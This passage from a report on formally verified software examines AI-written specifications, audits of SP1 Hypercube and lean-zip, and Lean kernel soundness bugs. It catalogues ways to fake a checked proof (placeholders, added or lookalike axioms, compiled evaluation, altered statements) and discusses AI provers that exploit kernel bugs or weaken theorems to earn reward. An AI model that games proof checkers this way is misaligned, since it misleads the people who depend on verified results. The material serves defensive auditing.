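Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, each had 83.3 percent of their translations accepted. Most of the rejections seem to have been the judge's mistakes. A review by AI models found a real translation error in only one of GPT-6 Astra's 25 rejected translations and three of Opus 5.5's 29. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen these textbooks in training. Even so, the older figures probably overstate how often the best current models mistranslate textbook mathematics.

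Textbook theorems have a settled meaning, which software requirements often lack. Agarwal and colleagues gave AI agents 581 problems from programming contests and asked them to write specifications for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8 percent of the problems, compared with 57.8 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, 51.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 21.5 and 25.5 percent for three open-weight models. Writing the program was often easier than specifying it. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, it could write a correct program for 153.

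Wang, Jiang and colleagues checked specifications that came with a successful Verus proof. They looked for vacuous specifications, ran test cases, and compared each specification with a reference version. Only 42.3 percent passed all three checks. Some of the other 57.7 percent may be correct, because a specification can also be flagged when an attempt to prove that it agrees with the reference fails, or when the reference contains a mistake. The test cases alone rejected 23.6 percent.

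The best results come from CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks in Lean. For each task, an AI system writes a specification from an English description, proves that it is equivalent to a human-written reference, writes a program, and proves the program correct. When CLEVER came out, the best AI systems completed only one task. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that a system based on Claude Opus 4.6 could write an arguably valid specification for 98.8 percent of the tasks. It got from description to proved program on 96.2 percent, excluding four tasks that were impossible as set. The AI systems themselves judged which specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected Claude's judgments and found them reliable.

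Under CLEVER's official scoring, however, no system completed more than 59 tasks, largely because the human-written references were poor. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In 15 tasks, the reference required the input to be valid and the output to be right, when it should have required the output to be right whenever the input is valid. No program can meet the faulty requirement, because a program doesn't control its input.

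Programs could still satisfy many of the flawed reference specifications, and Claude proved programs correct against 34 of them. It also proved two specifications equivalent to their references even though no program could satisfy either the specification or its reference. A human-written specification is therefore not much of a guarantee, and a company's high benchmark score means little until someone has checked the benchmark's specifications.

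### Testing a specification

An outsider can commission tests of a specification without following the proof. The cheapest is to ask for an example that meets all the theorem's hypotheses and have the proof assistant confirm that it does. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so this test would have exposed the flaw in Kimina's theorem. Wang, Jiang and colleagues automate a version of the test by trying to prove that no input can meet the hypotheses. If that proof succeeds, the theorem is vacuous. If it fails, the theorem may still be vacuous, so a concrete example is better evidence. But one example doesn't show that the hypotheses cover the inputs that matter. The search specification that excluded repeated numbers would pass with the list 1, 2, 3. A buyer should therefore supply some inputs from its own business and ask whether the theorem covers them. Testing the hypotheses also doesn't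 detect a weak conclusion such as "12 = 12".

To look for weak conclusions, a tester can plant a bug in the program and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't rule out that bug. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test using 903 faulty C programs submitted to programming contests. The researchers gave AI models each program and its English requirements, without mentioning that the program was wrong, and asked for a specification. A faithful specification should have made verification fail. Some of the faulty programs passed anyway, either because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or because the AI model had described what the program did instead of what it should do.

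Planted bugs reveal only the weaknesses that the tester thinks to look for. A failed proof can also be falsely reassuring, because proofs often depend on details of the code and may fail after a change that the specification allows. A specification that is too strict will reject good programs along with bad ones. The tester should therefore check that the proof failed because of the bug and that it still works after a harmless change.

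Running the specification itself on known cases avoids some of these problems. Agarwal and colleagues converted specifications into ordinary code that accepts or rejects a given input and output. They tested this code with the contests' official tests and with inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Including bad cases was essential, because GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted all the good cases for 77 percent of the problems, but also rejected bad inputs and wrong answers for only 58 percent. Asking an AI model to read the specification is a poor substitute, since GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications it had written.

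Testing a specification against known cases checks only a sample of the behavior it describes. In Wang, Jiang and colleagues' study, Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2 percent of the specifications that passed the test cases. Someone also has to know the right answers, and some properties are hard to test this way. For instance, whether a program keeps a password secret depends on everything an attacker might observe, so no single input and output can settle it.

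None of these tests shows that the model matches the code. To check that, Tolmach and Klaus suggest turning the model into a program, running it and the real program on the same automatically generated inputs, and comparing the results. The SysMoBench team instead records a real system as it runs, splits the record into single steps, and uses a tool to check whether the model allows each change of state. This shows which part of the model is wrong, but it can't assess code that didn't run during the recording. In one test of a lock, which stops programs from changing the same data at once, the recording didn't include one of the lock's operations. A model may also leave out so much detail that the check misses some differences from the code, for example by keeping only a log's length and last entry.

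Tolmach and Klaus prefer to produce the model with a mechanical translator based on a precise definition of the programming language. Engineers can prove such a translator correct, and when they find a mistake in one of its rules, the fix applies to every program. If an AI model translates the programs instead, someone has to check each result separately.

Finally, someone who knows the field should read the theorem and all the definitions it uses. It helps if the expert writes down what the theorem guarantees before seeing the company's claim, and then compares the two. Of these checks, only this one can reveal that everyone involved has misunderstood the purpose of the software. But experts miss things, too. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' human reviewers agreed only about 70 to 75 percent of the time on 69 translations that an AI judge had rejected.

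One of their disagreements was over a textbook statement about sets of matrices, which are grids of numbers. The statement assumed that every matrix in the set had an inverse, but the Lean translation left that condition out. Lean's mathematical library assigns every matrix an "inverse", using a grid of zeros when none exists, which made the translated statement false. The three reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. An expert in the subject may therefore need help from someone who knows the proof assistant. The errors in CLEVER support this, since 48 of the 80 flawed references contained mistakes in using Lean, while 21 contained misreadings of the English description.

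Sometimes the English description is ambiguous. In 13 CLEVER tasks, it allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference, most often about how to handle unusual inputs. An expert can point out the ambiguity, but the customer has to decide which reading it wants, preferably before the proof begins.

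## What does the proof take for granted?

A theorem with a sensible specification can still depend on assumptions that make it much weaker than the company's announcement suggests. Some are axioms, which apply throughout a project, or hypotheses, which limit individual theorems. Others may not appear in the theorems at all, because they concern how the code was translated into the proof assistant, the parts of the product that nobody proved anything about, or the trusted base. Investigators have traced these assumptions in detail for two products, a cryptographic system called SP1 Hypercube and a compression library called lean-zip.

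### The claim about SP1 Hypercube

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the program. Blockchain projects use such systems to confirm transactions, so a mistake can be expensive. Succinct says the previous version has secured more than $3 billion.

SP1 runs programs made of RISC-V instructions. RISC-V is an open standard that defines what a processor should do for each instruction, such as adding two numbers. Each time a program carries out an instruction, SP1 fills in a row of numbers in a table. Equations called constraints determine which rows are acceptable. For an addition, they should accept a row only if the result is the sum of the inputs. If the constraints accepted a wrong sum, someone could produce a valid cryptographic proof of a false result.

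In October 2025, Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced that the company and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify "the correctness of the entire core" by comparing SP1's constraints with the official machine-readable model of RISC-V. It lists 62 instructions: 41 for arithmetic and logic, 10 that are mostly jumps, and 11 for reading and writing memory.

Cody Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, compared this claim with the Lean files. His audit appeared on a website of the Ethereum Foundation, which had supported the verification work. The theorem about addition, put into words, is typical:

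> For every row of the addition table and every state of the RISC-V reference machine, if the row satisfies all the constraints, represents a real instruction and matches the machine's state, then SP1's addition changes that state exactly as the reference addition does.

### Axioms and hypotheses

A single Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The SP1 proofs added four axioms. Hypotheses take more work to find because somebody has to read each theorem. The table lists the four axioms and the most important hypotheses.

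| Assumption | Where it appears | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| SP1's own memory-protection feature is off | An axiom | With the feature on, SP1 can carry out instructions without checking that they belong to the program |
| The reference machine's channel to a host computer is off | An axiom | Nothing important, since the standard doesn't require the channel |
| The reference machine's memory-permission checks always succeed | Two axioms | Probably nothing, since SP1 never sets up these permissions |
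| The row satisfies the constraints | Every theorem | Faults in the cryptography that should enforce the constraints |
| The row matches the machine's state before the instruction | Every theorem | Faults in passing values from one instruction to another |
| The address is a multiple of the number of bytes written | Three theorems about writing to memory | Writes to other addresses |
| The address calculated for a certain jump is a multiple of 4 | One theorem | Some valid jumps, including those that SP1 got wrong |

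Axioms need particular care because one that contradicts the others would let Lean accept a proof of anything. Gunton found no such contradiction. The verifiers added the two axioms about permissions because a loop in the reference model exceeded Lean's limit on computing effort. Gunton considers both axioms true, but a buyer has to rely on his reading of the standard for that, rather than on Lean's kernel.

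The axiom about memory protection is harmless for customers who leave the feature off, but the proofs don't apply to those who turn it on. Few would expect a security feature to have that effect.

The verifiers expected to prove some of the hypotheses later. Next to the condition on memory addresses, they had left a comment that it "should eventually come from" another part of the proof. Such comments show an auditor where the verifiers expected to do more work.

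### Unproved links between the parts

Each theorem covers one instruction. Suppose a program writes 5 to memory and later reads it back. One theorem can show that SP1 wrote the number correctly, and another can show that SP1 read correctly from the memory described in the row. Neither shows that the memory still held the 5. SP1 relies on a separate lookup bus to pass values between tables, and on further checks to keep memory consistent. If these failed, the final answer could be wrong even if every row looked right on its own.

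Succinct disclosed in its announcement that it had not proved anything about memory consistency and had assumed that the lookup bus and the underlying cryptography were correct. It had also assumed that its tool for copying the constraints from SP1's source code into Lean made no mistakes. A competitor, the blockchain company Axiom (separate from Axiom Math), has since reported that its proof for a similar system, OpenVM, covers memory consistency as well as 45 instructions.

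Succinct assumed that the cryptography enforces the constraints, and this turned out to be false. To keep its cryptographic proofs short, SP1 checks several of them inside a new one. OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) describes a high-severity flaw in this step. SP1 used two descriptions of the size of its tables and never checked that they agreed. A malicious user could therefore get a combined proof from a proof that the ordinary checker would have rejected. Nobody demonstrated a full attack. Someone found the flaw through a bug bounty program, and Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0. The theorems about instructions could not have revealed the flaw, because they rely on the same assumption.

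### A bug that the theorem excluded

Programs use the RISC-V instruction JALR ("jump and link register") to jump to an address that they calculate as they run. The standard requires the processor to add two numbers, round the sum down to the nearest even number, and jump to that address. SP1 left out the rounding and checked that the unrounded sum was a multiple of 4, as every instruction's address in SP1 must be.

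If the sum is 1,001, for example, a RISC-V processor should continue from address 1,000, which is valid. SP1 instead tested 1,001, which is not a multiple of 4, and crashed.

The theorem about JALR assumed that the unrounded sum is a multiple of 4. Rounding doesn't change such a sum, so SP1 and the standard agree, and the proof succeeded. The theorem doesn't cover a sum of 1,001, which isn't a multiple of 4.

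An ordinary test suite exposed the bug. RISC-V's official compliance tests run short programs and compare the results with values computed in advance from a reference model. SP1 failed two of the 64 tests. One failure involved FENCE, an instruction that controls the order of memory operations. SP1 had never implemented it, and Succinct had not claimed to verify it. The other failure involved JALR, which was on Succinct's list.

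Gunton thinks the practical effect may be limited, because compilers almost never produce such jumps. But an attacker could write one deliberately to stop SP1 from producing a proof, which matters to a blockchain that can't continue without the proof.

### Why "soundness" was the accurate word

A system like SP1 is sound if it accepts only steps that the standard allows, and complete if it accepts every step that the standard allows. A customer who reads "correctness" would expect both, but Succinct and Nethermind set out to prove only soundness.

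The JALR bug was a failure of completeness. SP1 rejected a valid jump but did not accept an invalid one, so the bug didn't contradict any of the proofs. Removing the extra hypothesis wouldn't have exposed it either, because the theorem covers only rows that satisfy the constraints, and the constraints already reject a sum of 1,001. A version of SP1 that rejected every row would satisfy all the soundness theorems, because no row would meet their conditions.

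Soundness is still the more important property for security. Without it, someone could prove they own money they don't have, whereas a gap in completeness stops an honest user from getting a proof. Succinct was right to start with soundness, but it should have used that narrower word.

### What the audit found in the other proofs

After the JALR bug was discovered, Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks gave it to an AI agent as an example. He asked the agent to list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether those assumptions were reasonable under the RISC-V standard. The agent found faults that a review of the hypotheses alone would probably have missed.

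The theorem about SLTI, an instruction that compares a number with a constant, was vacuous because a copying error made it assume that the same entry in the row was both 0 and 1. SP1 itself handled SLTI correctly, and the repaired theorem was easy to prove. Four theorems about reading two or four bytes from memory compared SP1 with the standard's instruction for reading one byte. These four and two others contained "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof.

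| Type of instruction | Claimed | Fully proved | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | SLTI's theorem was vacuous |
| Jumps and related instructions | 10 | 7 | JALR's theorem excluded valid cases, and two instructions had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, and one instruction had no theorem |

By Gunton's count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct soundness proofs. Nethermind's contract covered only the arithmetic and logic instructions, and nearly all of its theorems held up. Succinct handled the other 21 instructions itself and properly proved 11 of them. Of the 11 instructions without a proper proof, Gunton reports a bug in SP1 itself only for JALR. The reported faults for the other ten are in the proofs.

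Lean flags any theorem that depends on "sorry", so its list of axioms would have revealed the six unfinished proofs, but not the contradictory hypotheses, the wrong reading size or the restriction on JALR. A company can therefore truthfully report that a theorem uses only standard axioms even when the theorem excludes cases that matter.

Gunton recommends stating a few theorems about the whole system, because readers struggle to work out what dozens of small ones prove together. He also wants companies to record the exact versions involved. The SP1 files did not identify which version of SP1 the constraints came from, so nobody could be sure which product the proofs applied to. He recommends that companies repeat the translation and the proofs after every relevant code change. He also recommends that they test each claim before publishing it and have both a person new to the project and an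 AI system review it.

He credits Succinct for publishing its assumptions, but concludes that the announcement "contained significant misleading statements", partly because it simplified for a general audience and partly because the proofs contained errors. The company's marketing then omitted the caveats. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* advertises "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints" and lists no assumptions.

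Succinct accepted the JALR report promptly and fixed the bug in version 6.1.0. It has also rebuilt the proofs in a newer project, *SP1 Lean*, which has soundness proofs for SP1's instruction tables with no "sorry" and no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. The project also includes proofs that the constraints in Lean match those in SP1's code, and it adds completeness proofs, five of which are unfinished. Its documentation calls the result "not yet an end-to-end proof" of the whole system, which is a more careful description than the original announcement gave of a weaker result.

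### Fuzzing a verified compression library

The SP1 audit concerned what the theorems covered. With lean-zip, the problems lay in software that the theorems did not cover at all. It is a Lean version of zlib, a library that countless programs use to compress data. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that Claude produced it with minimal human guidance, and he presents it as evidence that AI can already convert production software "to a verified form". The main theorem, put into words, is:

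> For all data smaller than one gigabyte, at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original.

The size limit is an assumption of the theorem. De Moura explains that the limit arose because Claude's proof relied on a cap on the number of steps, and that a human engineer would probably have avoided it. Slides published by Lean (2026) show a later version of the theorem in which the caller chooses the maximum size, so someone with three gigabytes of data can now raise the limit and the theorem will still apply.

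In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who blogs as kirancodes, tested the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail. He describes the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the work, also Claude, would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times. It also wrote 48 attack files based on known weaknesses in zlib.

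The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. In C, such errors let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and zlib has had many of them. Their absence in lean-zip is partly due to the Lean language, which prevents many memory errors even in programs without a correctness theorem. This kind of fuzzing mainly detects crashes and memory errors, so it is weaker evidence that the output is always right.

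The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. The more serious one was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that supplies memory to a running Lean program. To store a block of data, the runtime reserved space for the data plus 24 bytes. Computers store such sizes in a fixed number of digits, so a sum that is too large wraps around to a small number, like a car's odometer. For the largest possible size, adding 24 gave 23. The runtime then reserved only about 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory.

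A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the error, because it falsely listed its contents as being that size. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so it could have affected any program that used the same part of the runtime. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.29.1, and such a request now produces an out-of-memory error, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026).

The other bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program request more memory than the computer had and crash. The standard unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the ZIP file. The same check in lean-zip would have stopped both attacks, since both relied on a false size in a ZIP file.

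The faults were outside the verified code, as with the verified compiler CompCert. A buyer could have worked out where to look by asking which lean-zip files had theorems and what those theorems assumed about the runtime.

### What a round trip leaves open

The round-trip theorem is also weaker than "correct" suggests. It would hold for a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't by itself show that lean-zip makes data smaller or that other programs can read its output. The evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib is that it passes zlib's existing tests.

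The theorem also doesn't apply to files that lean-zip did not compress. A web browser, for example, mostly decompresses data that other software produced, and some of it may be damaged or malicious. The theorem doesn't guarantee that lean-zip will unpack a valid file from another program or reject a corrupt one.

One remedy is to compare the program with a formal specification of the file format. Senjak (2018) wrote one for Deflate, the compression format that zlib uses, in the proof assistant now called Rocq. He tested it on a well-known collection of sample files, since no proof could show that it matched the English standard. A proof that a program meets this specification is better evidence that it can exchange files with other programs than a round-trip proof is.

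### Shrinking the trusted base

The theorem about lean-zip concerns definitions written in Lean. The Lean compiler and then a C compiler must translate these definitions before a computer can run them, so the trusted base includes both compilers and the runtime. Engineers can remove some of these parts from the trusted base by proving theorems about code closer to what the computer runs.

Sometimes developers only replace one trusted part with another. SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses, adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy. According to the Lean project, SampCert's developers bypass the Lean compiler with their own translator, so users have to trust the translator instead. That is an improvement only if the translator is simpler or better tested than the compiler.

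Starting from existing code has a similar drawback. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate programs from Rust into Lean and use AI to help prove theorems about the result. Lean's kernel checks every proof, but not the translation. They note that other researchers had found cases in which Hax, one of the two translators, changed the meaning of the code. They therefore used Hax only on simple functions where they considered it reliable.

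Proving machine instructions correct directly avoids the need to trust a compiler. ZkSecurity, a security firm, describes an experiment in which AI agents write RISC-V instructions and prove them correct in Lean. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that hand-optimized instructions matched functions in Lean. This worked for tiny functions, but neither the programmer nor several AI models could make it work for larger ones.

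In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) worked with AI agents to prove theorems in Rocq about xv6, a complete small operating system of 6,657 lines. The theorems are about the exact bytes of the compiled program, so they don't assume that the compiler is correct. If the compiler had introduced an error that broke one of the proved properties, the proof would have failed.

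They also modeled the hardware in unusual detail, including several processor cores working at once, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures. For the cores they used the official RISC-V model, which the SP1 proofs also relied on. They found a bug in that model and another in the tool that translates it into Lean. These bugs show why Succinct was right to list the model and its translation as assumptions, though they may not have affected the SP1 proofs.

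Users of xv6 still have to trust Rocq, the hardware model and the physical processor. The proof doesn't cover every processor that the RISC-V standard permits, because some reorder memory operations more freely than the model allows. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system will respond to a command. If someone types a command to display "hello world", the system can display only those words or one of a list of permitted errors, but a system that never displayed anything would also satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point to a simple test for this, which is to start the system, type the command and see whether it responds.

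## Can the program that checks the proof be wrong?

Lean's kernel is a program, so it can have bugs like any other. The designers of Lean and Rocq kept their kernels small to limit that risk. A small kernel is also easier to inspect and to rewrite independently. The rest of a proof assistant is much larger, but a fault there normally leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

A soundness bug makes the checker accept a proof of something false. Once the checker accepts one false statement, that statement can be used to prove any other false statement. For example, if the checker accepts 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 500 gives 0 = 500, so someone could prove that an account missing $500 is missing nothing.

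### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

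The bug concerned definitions that refer to themselves inside another structure. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler form, and it could drop some parts of the original without checking them. Someone could prove a contradiction by hiding a nonsensical expression in one of those parts.

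Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger this bug, because the part of Lean that reads source files would have rejected the expression. An attacker had to write a program that runs inside Lean and sends the definition straight to the kernel. The bug affected versions up to 4.32.1. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the fixed version July 28.

Nanoda had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed about a week earlier, so the disproof passed only the older version. The disproof exploited both bugs with one expression, which Lean's kernel never inspected and the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

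### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's genuine Lean proof of it runs to 13 million lines. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed a fake proof short enough to fit in a screenshot, with Lean's check marks beside it.

This time the error was outside the kernel. Lean can establish the result of a calculation by working through the definitions step by step, or by compiling the calculation into fast machine code and accepting the answer without checking it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a case where the two methods disagreed about a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for a part at an extremely distant position, the function should return an empty text. It did so by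 Lean's definition, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove Fermat's theorem or any other statement.

Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of reviewing code. The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and dealt with the rest within five days, before Trail of Bits published its account.

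Neither the Lean team nor Trail of Bits mentions any genuine result that was withdrawn because of these two bugs. Someone writing a proof was unlikely to trigger either one by accident, since the first needed a deliberately malformed definition and the second needed an extremely large number and a method that experienced users already distrusted. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Eric Wieser calls the command for compiled evaluation "well-known to have soundness bugs".

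### Easier ways to fake a checked proof

Most fake proofs don't need a bug at all. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, presents seven tiny Lean files that all report a successful build. One is honest. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. They use some of the tricks in this table:

| Trick | Why the theorem is not really proved | What exposes it |
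|---|---|---|
| Placeholder, such as "sorry" | Part of the proof is missing | The list of axioms |
| Added axiom | The author assumed something instead of proving it | The list of axioms |
| Compiled evaluation | The result depends on the compiler and runtime | The list of axioms |
| Skipping the kernel | The kernel never saw the proof | Rechecking the stored proof |
| Altered definition or notation | The proof is of a different statement | Comparison with a trusted statement, or a careful reading |

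Placeholders are easy to miss in a large project. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's editor can show check marks beside a theorem even if the theorem relies on an earlier result that contains "sorry". Skipped proofs can be just as hard to notice, and they were part of the 2026 dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux.

The easiest defense is to check the list of axioms a proof depends on. An ordinary Lean proof uses at most three standard axioms, so anything else on the list needs an explanation. The fake Fermat proof had a fourth entry, which showed that it relied on compiled evaluation. Software should compare the list with the standard axioms, because people can misread the names. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Jason Yuen proves that 2 + 2 = 5 using an axiom whose name looks identical to a standard one because he replaced the letter "o"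 with the Greek omicron.

The list of axioms cannot reveal a bug in the kernel. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the July bug to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms. He advises organizations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with a corrected kernel.

### Rechecking with other kernels

Lean stores each proof in full so that other programs can check it again. A false proof then has to get past every checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that this is worth the trouble. He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that breaks down when the first one does. Isabelle uses an older design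 that protects the kernel from the rest of the program and doesn't need to store proofs.

Two days later, however, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one he found. Nobody had published a false proof based on these mistakes, so Paulson's observation still held, but a second checker would clearly have helped. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three further ways to prove a contradiction, which Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda accepted one of them, so a second checker would not always have been enough. Another of the three was in Lean's runtime, like the overflow found in the test of lean-zip, and did not affect checkers built without that runtime.

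A more thorough remedy is to verify the checker. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. Claude proved, in effect, that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recounts how people used con-leche to help check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

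Con-leche also has a trusted base. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about it, and a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a bad proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A single fault is unlikely to affect both versions, because they rely on different compilers and runtimes.

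Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, but they are not fully independent of each other. One is the Rust translation of con-leche. Another, lean4lean, follows the official kernel so closely that it had the July bug too. Size is also a problem, since one Lean project has passed 50 million lines and de Moura says the current method of rechecking with external kernels does not scale to projects that large.

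### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

More kernels don't help if a supplier has quietly changed the theorem. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, deals with this by keeping the statement and the proof apart. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, it works roughly like this:

1. The buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, writes a file that states the theorem without proving it.
2. The supplier provides a second file with the same theorem and a proof.
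3. Comparator processes both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops the supplier's code from interfering with the rest of the computer.
4. It confirms that the two statements match, including every definition they depend on.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms that the buyer allows.
6. It sends the proof to Lean's kernel and, if the buyer chooses, to other kernels.

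This stops all the tricks in the table, as long as the buyer's own file is right. It also catches some subtler ones. In January 2026, Hanson got past two other rechecking tools by passing off a negative number as a natural number (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*), but the trick did not work on comparator.

If the buyer compiles the supplier's files before running Comparator on the same computer, malicious code in them may alter the buyer's statement. Comparator also depends on its sandbox and on at least one of the chosen kernels rejecting a false proof. Comparator could accept the Collatz disproof even with the old version of nanoda as a second checker.

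Comparator cannot check whether the buyer's statement means what the buyer thinks it means. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates this with the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In his misleading version, two primes count as a solution if their sum minus the even number is 0. But when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is also 0. Since 3 + 3 − 20 therefore comes to 0, the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upward. All six kernel checks in comparator's online version correctly accepted the proof, because the misleading statement is true even though it is not the Goldbach conjecture.

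Statements with blanks for the supplier to fill in carry a similar risk. Suppose a buyer asks for a proof that a conjecture is equivalent to a blank, expecting the blank to be filled with "true" or "false". A supplier can instead fill it with the conjecture itself. The proof is then trivial, since every statement is equivalent to itself, and comparator accepts it. According to Lean's documentation, a person or another program must always check such answers.

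### AI provers that are rewarded for acceptance

Breitner writes that for many years people found very few bugs that threatened Lean's soundness. In the summer of 2026, however, Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs in the kernel and the code around it in under two months. These were the Collatz bug, the three in version 4.34.0, three more in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), and one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The fix for Hulin's bug appears in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), dated July 22.

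These bugs had seemed unimportant because they needed input that no honest mathematician would write. That is less reassuring when the prover is an AI. If training rewards a model whenever the kernel accepts a proof, exploiting a bug earns the same reward as doing the mathematics. The model may also make a huge number of attempts, and training reinforces whatever works. Lean's official guidance accordingly groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends comparator for both. After the Collatz disproof, de Moura commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted by Brossard).

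Breitner calls the worry that AI provers will deliberately exploit bugs in the proof checker "theoretical". He has not yet seen an AI agent try this in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, and he regards the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts.

His observation is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that nobody had yet systematically run the recommended tests on them. There is no sign that the Lean proofs are false, and the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. But anyone relying on a paper that does have Lean code should run the tests first.

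For a buyer, a kernel bug is a much smaller risk than a faulty theorem. The audit of SP1 Hypercube found unfinished proofs, a vacuous theorem and missing cases, but no proof that exploited the kernel. An AI prover that can edit the statement does not need to find a rare kernel bug, because weakening the theorem is easier. Once comparator has fixed the statement and the axioms, a kernel bug becomes a more likely way to get an invalid proof accepted, which is a good reason to check the proof with several up-to-date kernels. Keles says that comparator is becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof, and that people now consider possible kernel bugs when they discuss such proofs.

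## What did the 2026 dispute over verified cryptographic code show?

Libcrux is a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen wrote in the programming language Rust. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen marketed it as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance". A talk abstract from the OpenSSL Conference (2025) lists Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal among the projects that had adopted libcrux code. OSTIF's *High Assurance Cryptography and the Ethics of Disclosure w/ Nadim Kobeissi* adds Google and OpenMLS as users of libcrux or its companion library, hpke-rs.

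In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's signature code produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. The fault was in unverified code that replaced a missing processor instruction. Two months later, Nadim Kobeissi, who directs the consultancy Symbolic Software, began auditing Cryspen's libraries.

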